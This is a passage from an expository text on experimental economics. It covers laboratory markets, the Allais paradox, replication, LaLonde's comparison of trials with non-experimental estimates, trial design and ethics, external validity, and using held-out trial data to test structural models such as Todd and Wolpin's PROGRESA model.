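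Smith tested that suspicion by rerunning the design with cash payments, including about five cents a period as a normal profit. The market reached the predicted price by the second period, and in the third every trade was at $3.10. The false premise was the auxiliary assumption that writing a number on a card is enough to give someone a valuation. Laboratory economists have generally paid their subjects since then.

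The main result has held up well. In *Competitive Market Behavior*, Ikica and colleagues (2023) ran 104 double-auction markets with over 1,700 subjects, and prices converged on the prediction after a few periods. Early prices were typically too low, which favored buyers.

It's less clear what this success confirms. Asikis and Nax (2026), in *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency*, cite simulations by Gode and Sunder in which computerised traders bid at random, subject only to a budget limit, and still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Cliff and Bruten later found that when supply and demand are lopsided, prices converge only if traders do at least some simple learning. So an accurate price in a double auction is weak evidence that the traders are good at calculating. Much of the accuracy comes from the auction's rules, and changing them changes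 the results. When Smith let only sellers call out prices, he expected prices to stay high, but after the first period they fell below the prediction and stayed there until buyers could bid again. Kimbrough and Smyth, in *Testing the boundaries of the double auction*, found that prices leave the competitive level when traders have market power, but not merely because all traders know one another's values and costs.

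### Allais and expected utility

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, weights it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices inconsistent with the theory. They are easiest to understand as a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of francs.

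| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take A over B and D over C. Writing u for utility, A over B requires

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

and D over C requires exactly the opposite. The theory leaves u almost completely free, which usually makes it hard to refute, but here no choice of u helps. The last column of the table shows why. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. Without them the two choices are identical.

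In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums. Of their subjects, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenters took the 66% chance of 2,400 out of both options, 83% preferred the 33% chance of 2,500 to the 34% chance of 2,400. Expected utility rules out this pattern, and random slips don't explain it, because they should produce the opposite reversal about as often.

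Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, replaces probabilities with decision weights, so that a percentage point counts for more near certainty than in the middle of the range. With the weights they estimated in 1992, the step from 99% to 100% counts about seventeen times as much as the step from 33% to 34%, which is enough to produce both majority choices. The 1979 version could imply that people would choose an option that was worse in every respect, a flaw the 1992 version removed. But with Allais's own numbers, the 1992 estimates wrongly predict that people will choose B. The estimates came from choices about a few hundred dollars at most, and they overstate the appeal of 500 million francs.

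The statistician Leonard Savage, who had chosen A and D, laid the options out by ticket, changed his mind about D, and concluded that he had corrected an error. He kept expected utility as an account of how people ought to choose. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky explained the principle to students in 1974, many went on violating it. The theory also remained useful as an approximation. In 1989 John Conlisk altered the Allais options so that none was certain and every prize had some chance under each, and violations became rarer and no longer went mostly in one direction. Most applied economics still uses expected utility. This is defensible where nothing is certain but harder to defend for insurance, which people buy for certainty.

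### Predicting choices before seeing them

When a model fails a test, it is easy to revise it to fit the results it failed to predict. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Alvin Roth and colleagues prevented this with a contest, described in *A Choice Prediction Competition* (2010). They randomly generated problems that offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, ran experiments on 60 of them, and published the results. They then invited other researchers to submit models that would predict the choices in 60 new problems from the same generator. Fourteen teams entered, and they had to submit their models before they could see the new results.

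Three contests compared how well models predicted people's choices between gambles. In one, subjects read a description of each gamble, and the best predictions came from a version of prospect theory that included random error in people's choices. In the other two, subjects learned about the gambles by trying them, and the best models assumed that people rely on a small sample of past outcomes. Someone who has tried a gamble five times has probably never seen a disastrous outcome that occurs one time in 20, and so behaves as if it couldn't happen. Prospect theory predicts the opposite, because it gives rare events extra weight.

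*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) reports a later contest that mixed both kinds of problem and included Allais's paradox among fourteen known anomalies. The organisers published a baseline model, which assumes that people estimate each option's average payoff fairly well and adjust the estimate with a few outcomes they imagine or remember. The winner was a variant of that baseline. Its mean squared error was about 0.009 against the baseline's 0.010, a typical miss of roughly 9.5 percentage points instead of 10 in the share of people choosing an option. The entrants improved little on the baseline, which is some evidence that it was already good, but does not show how much of the predictable variation it captured. The test problems came from the same generator as the practice ones, and the subjects from a similar pool, so the contest could not show how the models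 would do with other people or with choices unlike gambles.

### Whether the results repeat

All this assumes that laboratory results replicate. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, with analysis plans posted in advance and samples large enough to give at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven of the 18 gave a significant effect in the same direction. Seven failed, where one or two failures would be expected if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. Four of those seven effects were close to zero. On average the new effects were 66% as large as the originals, so anyone who uses a published laboratory effect in a policy model should probably shrink it first.

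The original p-values partly predicted which studies would replicate. Of the eight studies with an original p-value below 0.01, only one failed. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand expected about 75% to replicate, which was a little optimistic.

The largest newer project found a lower rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about 49% of the papers replicated. Of the 24 economics papers, 42.5% replicated. That group includes finance and isn't limited to laboratory work, so the lower figure doesn't show that laboratory economics has got worse. The samples are also small. With 18 studies, a result of 61% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The measured rate also depends on how success is defined, and Tyner and colleagues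 got rates from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions.

They also warn that a result can replicate and still be misinterpreted. Double auction prices, for example, are about as repeatable as anything in economics, yet traders who act at random can produce much the same outcome.

### Stakes, time and habits

Experimenters can raise the stakes only as far as their budgets allow. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury multiplied the prizes in a gambling experiment by up to ninety. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were paid in cash, but chose much as before when the prizes were hypothetical. No experimenter can pay out the sums people risk on a house or a career, or Allais's prizes.

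Time is a harder limit on laboratory experiments. Smith's trading periods lasted five to ten minutes, and he held supply and demand fixed so that prices could settle. He pointed out that real markets rarely offer these conditions. Laboratory sessions are also too short to follow a worker who retrains after losing a job, or a saver who waits thirty years for a pension.

Subjects also bring their own habits to the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Students usually offer 40% to 50%. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. A model fitted to students may therefore reflect the institutions they grew up with, and a session of an hour or two can't show how people would behave after a lifetime under different ones. This is one reason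 economists also run experiments outside the laboratory.

Asikis and Nax are trying to apply laboratory knowledge to real markets. An exchange can see its bids and prices but not what traders would have been willing to pay, so it can't tell how much of the possible gain its market achieves. A laboratory experimenter knows both. Asikis and Nax trained models on half of the 104 markets that Ikica and colleagues had run, to infer the hidden quantities from bids, offers and prices, and tested the models on the other half. From the second round on, once there had been at least one trade, the best model's estimate of the theoretical price had a median error of 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the benchmark rule of taking the latest traded price. For the share of possible gains achieved, the best model's error was 6.6%, compared with 6.8% for a rule that looked up the typical figure for similar markets.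 The models were more useful at the very start, before any trade, when there was no latest price to copy, although the best price estimate was then off by 13.5%.

Asikis and Nax have not yet tried the models on field data. Many business exchanges use sealed bids or requests for quotes instead of double auctions, valuations shift with demand, and buyers care about delivery as well as price. Applying a model trained in the laboratory also requires assuming that professional traders hide their valuations in about the same way as laboratory subjects do. Asikis and Nax acknowledge that they still have to work out how to check the estimates, since traders' true valuations are not observed in a real market.

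## Randomised experiments in real settings

An experimenter who wants to test whether a year of steady work raises people's earnings two years later has to give some people that work. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC), an American research organisation, did this at ten sites in the mid-1970s. Its National Supported Work programme guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and people who had dropped out of high school. MDRC randomly chose which qualified applicants got the jobs, and the others got no help from the programme.

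### What random assignment adds

MDRC ran the trial to find out whether the programme worked. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, the economist Robert LaLonde (1986) used it to test economists' methods of estimating a programme's effect without a lottery. If those methods are reliable, economists should be able to replace MDRC's control group with a comparison group from elsewhere and get the same answer as the trial. In the trial, the programme raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's earnings in 1979 by $851, in 1982 prices.

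The simplest method compares only the trainees' own earnings before and after the programme. Their average rose from $3,066 in 1975 to $5,976 in 1978, which suggests a gain of $2,910. But the control group gained $2,063 over the same years without the programme. People often enter training after a bad year and would have recovered anyway, a pattern known as "Ashenfelter's dip", which *Labour by Design* (2022) describes as a form of self-selection. The men in this programme had earned only about half as much in the year before training as in the year before that.

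LaLonde therefore drew comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the usual methods of the time. These are the estimated effects on men's earnings:

| Method | MDRC's control group | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
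| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| The same, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Difference in 1978 earnings at equal 1975 earnings | $897 | −$2,380 | −$1,543 |
| Adjusted for everything on record | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly affects the results when the comparison group is MDRC's control group, but with the survey groups it determines whether the programme appears to have helped or done great harm. The men in the surveys were older and better educated than the trainees, and had earned four to six times as much in 1975. Each method makes a different assumption about how to adjust for that advantage.

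Economists can try to identify bad estimates by checking them against earnings from before the programme, when its effect must have been zero. LaLonde found that this helps but isn't enough. One of his comparison groups consisted of women who were on welfare in 1975 and had no job when surveyed in 1976. They had earned nearly the same as the female trainees before the programme, and every method gave an estimate of about $3,000, roughly three and a half times the trial's. A researcher without the trial's result would have had no reason to doubt that estimate.

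The trial's own estimates were imprecise. The standard error of the men's $886 was $476, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.069. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. At 27 months, MDRC's interviewers reached 72% of the treatment group and 68% of the controls. LaLonde thought any resulting bias was small, but if the missing controls were missed because they were busy working, the trial overstated the programme's effect.

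### Trying to do without the lottery

Dehejia and Wahba thought that LaLonde's methods failed because they compared the trainees with very different men. In papers published in 1999 and 2002, they estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his age, schooling, race and past earnings would be in the programme. They then compared each trainee with survey men who had similar scores and discarded the rest. They included only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, because one year of past earnings can't distinguish a man who always earned little from one who had a bad year. For the remaining 185 trainees, the trial's estimated effect was $1,794, and matching gave a similar estimate.

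Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, reanalysed the data and found that the estimates depended heavily on which characteristics went into the score and which men went into the sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had reused scores built for one group of men on other groups. With a new score for each group, Dehejia's estimates came close to the trial's result in all three disputed samples. For LaLonde's original men, matching gave $880 with one survey and $863 with the other, against $886 in the trial. The standard errors of these estimates were $817 and $1,020, so even an unbiased method would usually have missed by hundreds of dollars, and the close agreement was partly luck.

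Dehejia then swapped the scores between samples to see how fragile the estimates were. For LaLonde's men, one swap changed the estimate from a gain of $880 to a loss of $1,419. He concluded that a careful researcher without trial results would have rejected the method for two of the samples and trusted it only for the one he and Wahba had first used.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, found that even the trusted sample failed a basic check. They treated 1975 earnings as the outcome. The men had not yet entered the programme, so its true effect on those earnings was zero. Estimates using the trial's control group were close to zero, but with the survey men all the methods gave estimates of large losses. Imbens and Xu also found that modern methods tend to give similar estimates once the researcher drops men who have no counterpart in the other group,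 but those estimates can all be wrong.

Todd and Wolpin report that in another training trial, non-experimental methods did well only under certain conditions. The trainees and the comparison group had to live in the same local labour markets and answer the same questionnaires, and the data had to cover most of what leads people to enrol. Griffen and Todd (2017), in *Assessing the Performance of Nonexperimental Estimators for Evaluating Head Start*, tested such methods on Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. Some methods closely reproduced the trial's results, but a researcher would have struggled to know in advance which ones would do so for a given outcome. Checks on data from before the programme removed the worst estimates but not others with substantial bias. The bias also varied more between outcomes, such as test scores and parents' employment, than between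 methods, so nobody can certify a method as reliable in general.

In the latest reassessment, *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) accepted that there would be some bias and measured how large it usually is. They used tax records for 327 million American adults and the results of 37 trials of training and employment programmes. For each trial they set the control group aside, as LaLonde had done, and trained a machine-learning model on people outside the programme to predict what each participant would have earned without it, mainly from long work histories. They then subtracted the prediction from actual earnings. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the trials. Their typical error was $2,073 a year, slightly less than the $2,126 typical error due to chance in the trials themselves. On the same trials, the typical error from bias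 alone was $4,485 for LaLonde's kind of regression and $1,717 for the new method.

This is a real advance, but an error of $2,073 means a margin of about $4,060 either way. That is good enough for Year Up United, a training programme whose trial found a gain of $9,627 a year and for which the model estimated $10,116. It can't tell a programme worth $2,000 a year from a useless one, though the average trial can't either. The correlation is also high partly because the programmes differ so much, with effects in the trials from −$1,188 to $27,303. And researchers know the size of the model's error only because the 37 trials exist. Chetty and colleagues say that anyone who wants to use the approach in another field needs trials from that field first. (Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

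*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) shows why randomised trials in real settings matter. Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for randomly chosen computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. For a general measure of performance, careful analysis of the users who opted in matched the trial's result. For the problem that Microsoft wanted the feature to reduce, the best methods estimated a fall of 54%, but the trial found 43%. The 54% estimate easily passed the usual test for hidden bias, which checks only whether an unmeasured factor could have produced the whole effect.

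### How many people a trial needs

Less than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States have a randomised trial behind them, according to Chetty and colleagues, and one reason is cost. The size of a trial depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

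n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, a unit that measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about what the main Head Start trial found for cognitive skills during the preschool years, needs 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group.

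This is enough to show that a programme does something, but testing a model usually takes more. If one model predicts an effect of 0.10 and another predicts 0.15, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.05 to tell them apart. Because the formula squares d, halving the difference quadruples the sample, to about 6,270 people in each group. National Supported Work cost about $6,800 per man, and at that rate the jobs alone would cost about $43 million for the treatment group, in 1982 prices.

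The required sample grows again if researchers have to assign whole classes or villages rather than individuals. Children in one class share a teacher, so the fiftieth child adds less information than the first. If a share r of the variation in outcomes lies between groups of m people, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. For groups of 50 and r = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the 6,270 people in each arm become about 37,000, or 740 villages.

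Even firms with millions of customers can struggle to measure small effects. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online advertising trials by American retailers and brokerages. Spending varies enormously from person to person, with a standard deviation often ten times the average, while an advertisement costs so little per person that a slight increase in spending would pay for it. The median confidence interval for the return on the advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm could run such a trial and still not know whether it had lost half the money it spent on advertising or made a 50% profit. Lewis and Rao calculated that an informative trial could easily need more than ten million person-weeks of data.

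### Withheld benefits, harm and consent

In its randomised trial, MDRC turned away about half of the people who qualified for its jobs. The usual defence of such trials is that there are fewer places than applicants and nobody yet knows whether the programme helps, so a lottery is a fair way to share the places. This defence is weaker when there is enough money for everybody or when there is already good evidence that the programme helps.

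It does not cover trials that impose something unpleasant. In 1981 and 1982 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman had police in Minneapolis respond to minor domestic violence by arresting the assailant, advising both people, or sending the assailant away for eight hours, with the response chosen at random. Police could therefore make an arrest the victim didn't want, or not make one the victim did want.

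A trial in Nairobi caused a bigger dispute. *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* (Coville, Galiani, Gertler and Yoshida, 2020) reports a trial run with the city's water utility, which sent disconnection notices to randomly chosen property owners in arrears and cut off those who still didn't pay. Payments rose substantially, whereas visits by staff to encourage payment had no effect. Critics objected that many of the people who lost their water were tenants, who had neither run up the debt nor agreed to take part. The researchers replied that disconnection for non-payment was already the utility's policy. This is a good answer for households the utility would have cut off anyway. But if the trial led the utility to enforce its policy more often, the research caused the extra disconnections, and the tenants' lack of consent matters a great deal.

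Asking for consent can also affect the results. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. An ethical trial can therefore be a slightly worse guide to what a compulsory policy would do.

### What a trial's data leave out

Women in the National Supported Work trial earned $4,625 more than the controls in 1977, when many still held programme jobs. By 1979 the gap was $851. If MDRC had stopped collecting data in 1977, it would have reported a gain more than five times the 1979 figure. However, Chetty and colleagues estimate that training programmes with large gains after two years generally still have them after ten to fifteen. Sponsors usually have to decide whether to expand a programme long before those later results are available.

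Trials also tend to test only one version of a programme. Todd and Wolpin attribute this to cost and mention the Mexican school-subsidy trial, which tested a single schedule of payments. Such a trial reveals little about the effect of a subsidy half the size. Even one version may combine different treatments. Some National Supported Work trainees in Hartford worked at a petrol station and others at a printing shop, and the $886 estimate is an average over all such jobs.

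Trials can also miss equilibrium effects, which are changes in prices, wages or other people's behaviour that appear only when a programme is large. In a hypothetical town with 60 vacancies, 100 trainees and 100 controls, 30 people from each group would find work without the programme. With it, 40 trainees and 20 controls do. Comparing the two groups suggests that training raises employment by 20 percentage points, but the programme has only changed which 60 people have jobs.

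Researchers can measure some equilibrium effects if they randomise whole places. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomised which of 653 villages received the money and how many villages in each surrounding area did, so they could compare areas that got a lot with areas that got a little. The transfers came to more than 15% of the local economy's annual output. Households that received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought from local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and each dollar increased local income by an estimated $2.50 or so. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have missed the gains to households that received nothing and underestimated the benefit. However, the money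 came from outside the area. If a government had to tax Kenyans to pay for the transfers, the taxes would reduce spending somewhere, and this trial could not measure that effect.

### Whether results hold elsewhere

External validity is how well a result from one place, group or scale holds in another. For social programmes it is often poor. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, collected results from 635 studies of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers and deworming. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, predictions based on the other studies got the direction of a new study's effect right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities.

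DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found a similar gap for nudges, small changes such as rewording a letter that reminds people to claim a benefit. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American units that design nudges for governments, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals had mostly published trials that happened to show large effects, so the typical nudge probably never had an effect that large, even in academic trials.

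Kenya provides a cleaner test of what happens when a programme is scaled up. Trials in the west of the country had found that extra teachers on short contracts improved pupils' test scores, and the government set out to hire 18,000 of them. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly assigned 192 schools across the country to get a contract teacher from an international charity, one from the government, or none. Scores rose by nearly 0.2 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's, though the contracts were identical. The researchers trace the difference to political opposition, which delayed the government's programme and led its teachers to understand the contract terms differently. The original finding held for programmes run by a charity, but using it to forecast the national reform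 also meant assuming that the employer made no difference.

A result can vary even when the programme and its managers stay the same. Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up United raised annual earnings by $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for 2017 and $9,077 for 2022, and that its effect also differed widely between cities. They calculate that for a city one standard deviation above average, an estimate based on the 2013–14 trial would typically be off by $7,050, more than three times the error of their own estimate.

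Trials of the same programme sometimes find different effects because their control groups have different alternatives. Kline and Walters, in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that about a third of the children in Head Start would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Suppose, for illustration, that Head Start raises test scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with staying at home and by nothing compared with another preschool. A trial would then find an average effect of 0.10, while in a town with no other preschools the effect would be 0.15, even if the children and classrooms were exactly alike. An economist who knew about the alternatives could predict both numbers.

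Jim Manzi, who founded a software company that runs experiments for businesses, attributed this variability in City Journal to "causal density", the number and complexity of the causes that affect an outcome. Physicists can assume that gravity works the same way everywhere, and vaccine researchers can assume that human bodies respond alike, but a literacy programme that works in one school may fail in the next for reasons that nobody recorded. In the Minneapolis trial, arrest led to fewer repeat calls for domestic violence, and many police forces adopted mandatory arrest. Researchers then repeated the trial in six places, and arrest reduced repeat offending in three and increased it in three. Sherman suggested that arrest shames people in stable communities with high employment and angers them elsewhere. Manzi points out that this is a new hypothesis, which only more trials in both kinds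 of community can test.

Manzi also reviewed 122 criminology trials with at least 100 subjects each. About 20% showed a significant reduction in crime. Independent researchers had formally replicated four of those successes, and none worked consistently when repeated. Of the 22 types of programme with more than one American trial, only one worked every time.

These counts are discouraging, but "worked every time" is too strict a standard for small trials. If a programme really reduces offending by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 50 people in each group will find a significant effect only about 17% of the time. Two such trials would both succeed about 3% of the time, so Manzi's list would show this effective programme as unreliable in the other 97%. The three-to-three split for arrest is also ambiguous, since a policy with no effect anywhere would tend to produce the same result. The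 Year Up estimates are better evidence that results are local, because Chetty and colleagues found that the differences between cities and years were larger than chance and bias could explain.

Manzi's remedy is to run many cheap trials. Capital One, a credit-card company, was reportedly running more than 60,000 tests a year by 2000, on questions like whether a blue envelope brings in more profitable customers than a white one. Governments can do some of this too, and American states ran more than 30 trials during the welfare reforms of the 1990s. But such trials won't help with a decision like the American stimulus bill of 2009, which Manzi also discusses. Nobel laureates disagreed about whether the bill would work, and whatever happened to unemployment afterwards, an economist could say that it would have been higher or lower without the bill.

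Kling's *Do We Need ESSP?* uses Manzi's argument to urge scepticism about ambitious government schemes, and quotes a law of social science from his family: "Sometimes it's this way and sometimes it's that way." But uncertainty about what a policy will do doesn't by itself favour the status quo, whose effects are often just as poorly understood.

### Whether trials deserve special trust

Angus Deaton, an economist, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher, objected to automatically ranking randomised trials above other evidence. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they start by explaining that random assignment, contrary to a common belief, makes two groups alike only on average over many repetitions of a trial. In any single trial, the groups will differ by chance, sometimes in ways that matter. If a few people have very high earnings, for example, the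 result can depend on which group they land in.

An unbiased estimate can therefore be further from the truth than a slightly biased one that varies less. Chetty and colleagues later found an example in which their biased estimates had a slightly smaller typical error than the trials. Deaton and Cartwright also argue that a trial can show that a programme worked somewhere, but that applying the result elsewhere takes other knowledge, such as why it worked and what conditions it needed. They want researchers to combine trials with theory and other kinds of evidence.

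In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), Guido Imbens defended randomised experiments against an earlier critique by Deaton and placed them at the top of the hierarchy of evidence. In his 2018 commentary on Deaton and Cartwright, he was more optimistic than they were about how economists use trials. He saw the growth of experiments as part of a wider improvement, in which researchers pay more attention to what justifies a causal claim and develop better methods for both experimental and non-experimental data.

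The two sides disagree less about the statistics than about which error is more dangerous. Imbens worried mainly about confident analyses of poor data that give absurd answers, such as LaLonde's −$15,578. Deaton and Cartwright worried that a ministry would hire 18,000 teachers on the basis of one good trial. Imbens has the better case on whether a programme worked where it ran, since even Chetty's method depends on trials to estimate its likely error. The evidence from the Kenyan schools supports Deaton and Cartwright's doubts about whether a programme will work elsewhere.

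### From an effect to a model

A trial can measure an effect without explaining it. The $886 earnings gain in MDRC's trial fits a model in which a year of work teaches men useful skills, but it also fits one in which they learn nothing and leave with a reference that employers trust. The trial can't distinguish between these models because both predict higher earnings for the men who got the jobs. An economist would have to find a case where the predictions differ, such as a programme that provides references without the year of work.

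A trial can directly test two models that predict different sizes of effect, but it may provide only weak evidence for choosing between them. The two models discussed earlier predict effects of 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations. In a trial with 1,570 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.036, so even a result of exactly 0.10 would multiply the odds in favour of the first model by only 2.7. With 6,270 people in each group, the same result would multiply them by about 50. The smaller trial could easily find a statistically significant effect and still provide little evidence about which model is right.

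A larger sample doesn't help to choose between models that predict the same result for the programme being tested. The transport office's equation and a structural model of commuters might both predict that card-holders who pay 10% more will make 2.8% fewer trips. If the fare lottery shows a 2.8% drop, it supports both equally. The two models still make very different predictions about free buses. To test those predictions, the office would have to give some passengers free travel or look for a city that has already done so.

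## Holding back experimental data to test a model

The fare lottery could also test the office's structural model of commuters, provided that the modeller does not see half of the results. The modeller gets the records of the card-holders who kept paying the old fare, estimates how they weigh money against travel time, and predicts how many trips the others made at the higher fare. The office opens the other card-holders' records only after the modeller has made this prediction. Those records are a holdout sample, data kept away from the model's builders and used only to check its predictions.

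Holding back the treatment data is a harder test than holding back a random tenth of all the records. Everyone in the control group paid the same fare, so the modeller has to infer how people respond to fares from how they respond to other costs, such as fuel. Because the office assigned the fares at random, a large prediction error would count against the model.

### Early trials

Economists had both trials and models for years before anyone combined them in this way. In the 1970s American researchers ran several trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of the payment for each dollar the family earns. The main worry was that people would work less. Robert Moffitt used a model of working hours to forecast the effects of the trial in Gary, Indiana, and in 1987 Burtless collected many comparisons between trials and models. The estimated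 response of working hours to the tax rate was somewhat larger in the models than in the trials. But the trials had design problems too, so nobody could tell which estimate was wrong. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, nobody fitted a model to data from one arm of these trials and used it to predict the results in the other.

In 1985, David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a trial that had offered rent subsidies to randomly chosen low-income families. He estimated the model from the control families alone, forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Hardly anyone followed his example for about two decades.

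### Predicting a programme from data without it

Todd and Wolpin explain how data from people who were never offered a programme could predict its effect. Their example is an imaginary welfare benefit for mothers who do not work. One woman has 100 of income from other sources and a job offer that pays 300, and the government offers her 80 if she stays at home. Another woman has other income of 180, a job offer that pays 220 and no benefit.

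| | Total if she works | Total if she stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Income 100, wage 300, benefit 80 | 400 | 180 |
| Income 180, wage 220, no benefit | 400 | 180 |

The two women have the same options, so if they have the same tastes they will make the same choice. In general, a benefit b makes a woman with income y and wage w choose like one with income y + b and wage w − b, because

total if she works = y + w = (y + b) + (w − b)

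total if she stays at home = y + b

An economist can therefore check what share of women in the control group with income 180 and wage 220 work. If 62% of them do, compared with 70% of control-group women like the first woman, the economist predicts that the benefit will cut employment among women like her by 8 percentage points. Repeating this for every woman in the sample and averaging the results gives the predicted effect of the whole programme. To predict the effect of a different benefit, the economist only has to change the matches. The method does not require an equation for women's preferences.

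The method assumes that women's unrecorded tastes for work are unrelated to their incomes and wages. If women with low wage offers also tend to dislike their jobs more, the matches will give biased predictions. The method also needs matches to exist. With a benefit of 320, the first woman would have to be matched to someone with an income of 420 and a wage of −20, and no survey contains such a person. For large benefits, and for the many programmes that aren't equivalent to a change in income and wage, economists have to write down equations for preferences and trust them beyond the range of the data, much as the transport office would for free buses.

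The argument fails altogether if the programme matters to people in some way besides money. Suppose claiming welfare embarrasses the first woman as much as losing 30 would. Staying at home is then worth 150 to her instead of 180, and she chooses like a woman with income 150 and wage 250. The control group's records can't reveal the 30, because nobody in that group could claim the benefit. Economists call this embarrassment stigma. They can estimate it only from people who were offered the benefit, by counting how many of those who qualified didn't claim. This count can mislead, since some apparent non-claimants may not have qualified.

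Modellers can avoid this problem by building the model on the treatment group, whose choices reflect both the money and the embarrassment, and then predicting the control group's choices by setting the benefit to zero. Which group to hold back therefore depends on how the modeller thinks the programme affects people.

### School payments in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The programme, PROGRESA, paid 70 pesos a month for a child in the third grade, and by the ninth grade it paid 225 pesos for a boy and 255 for a girl. Together with health and nutrition payments, these grants came to about a quarter of an average family's income. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until the end of 1999. After a year, the payments had raised attendance by 5 to 15 percentage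 points, depending on the children's age and sex.

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict those effects without data on families that had received the money. Schools charged no fees, so the researchers could not observe how attendance responded to price. But older children could work, and their wages varied. A family that gets 200 pesos for sending a child to school, when the child could have earned 500, has the same options as a family that gets no payment but has 200 pesos more income and a child who could earn 300. Variation in children's wages can therefore be used in place of variation in payments.

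In Todd and Wolpin's model, a married couple decides every year whether to have another baby and whether each child goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, goes out to work. The couple looks ahead, so it weighs the later value of a child's schooling as well as this year's lost wages. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on landless families in the control villages, and on similar families in the other villages before the payments started. They held back the 1998 data from those other villages, where the payments had begun by then.

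Nearly all children under 12 attended school with or without the money, so a prediction of their attendance was unlikely to fail. The table gives the results for older children. The measured effect is the difference in attendance between paid and unpaid villages. The predicted effect is the attendance the model predicts for children in the unpaid villages if they had been paid, minus their actual attendance.

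| Children | Attendance when paid, measured | Attendance when paid, predicted | Effect, measured | Effect, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 12–15 behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Boys aged 12–15 behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Girls aged 13–15 behind, primary school finished | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 | 16.2 |
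| Boys aged 13–15 behind, primary school finished | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 | 15.7 |

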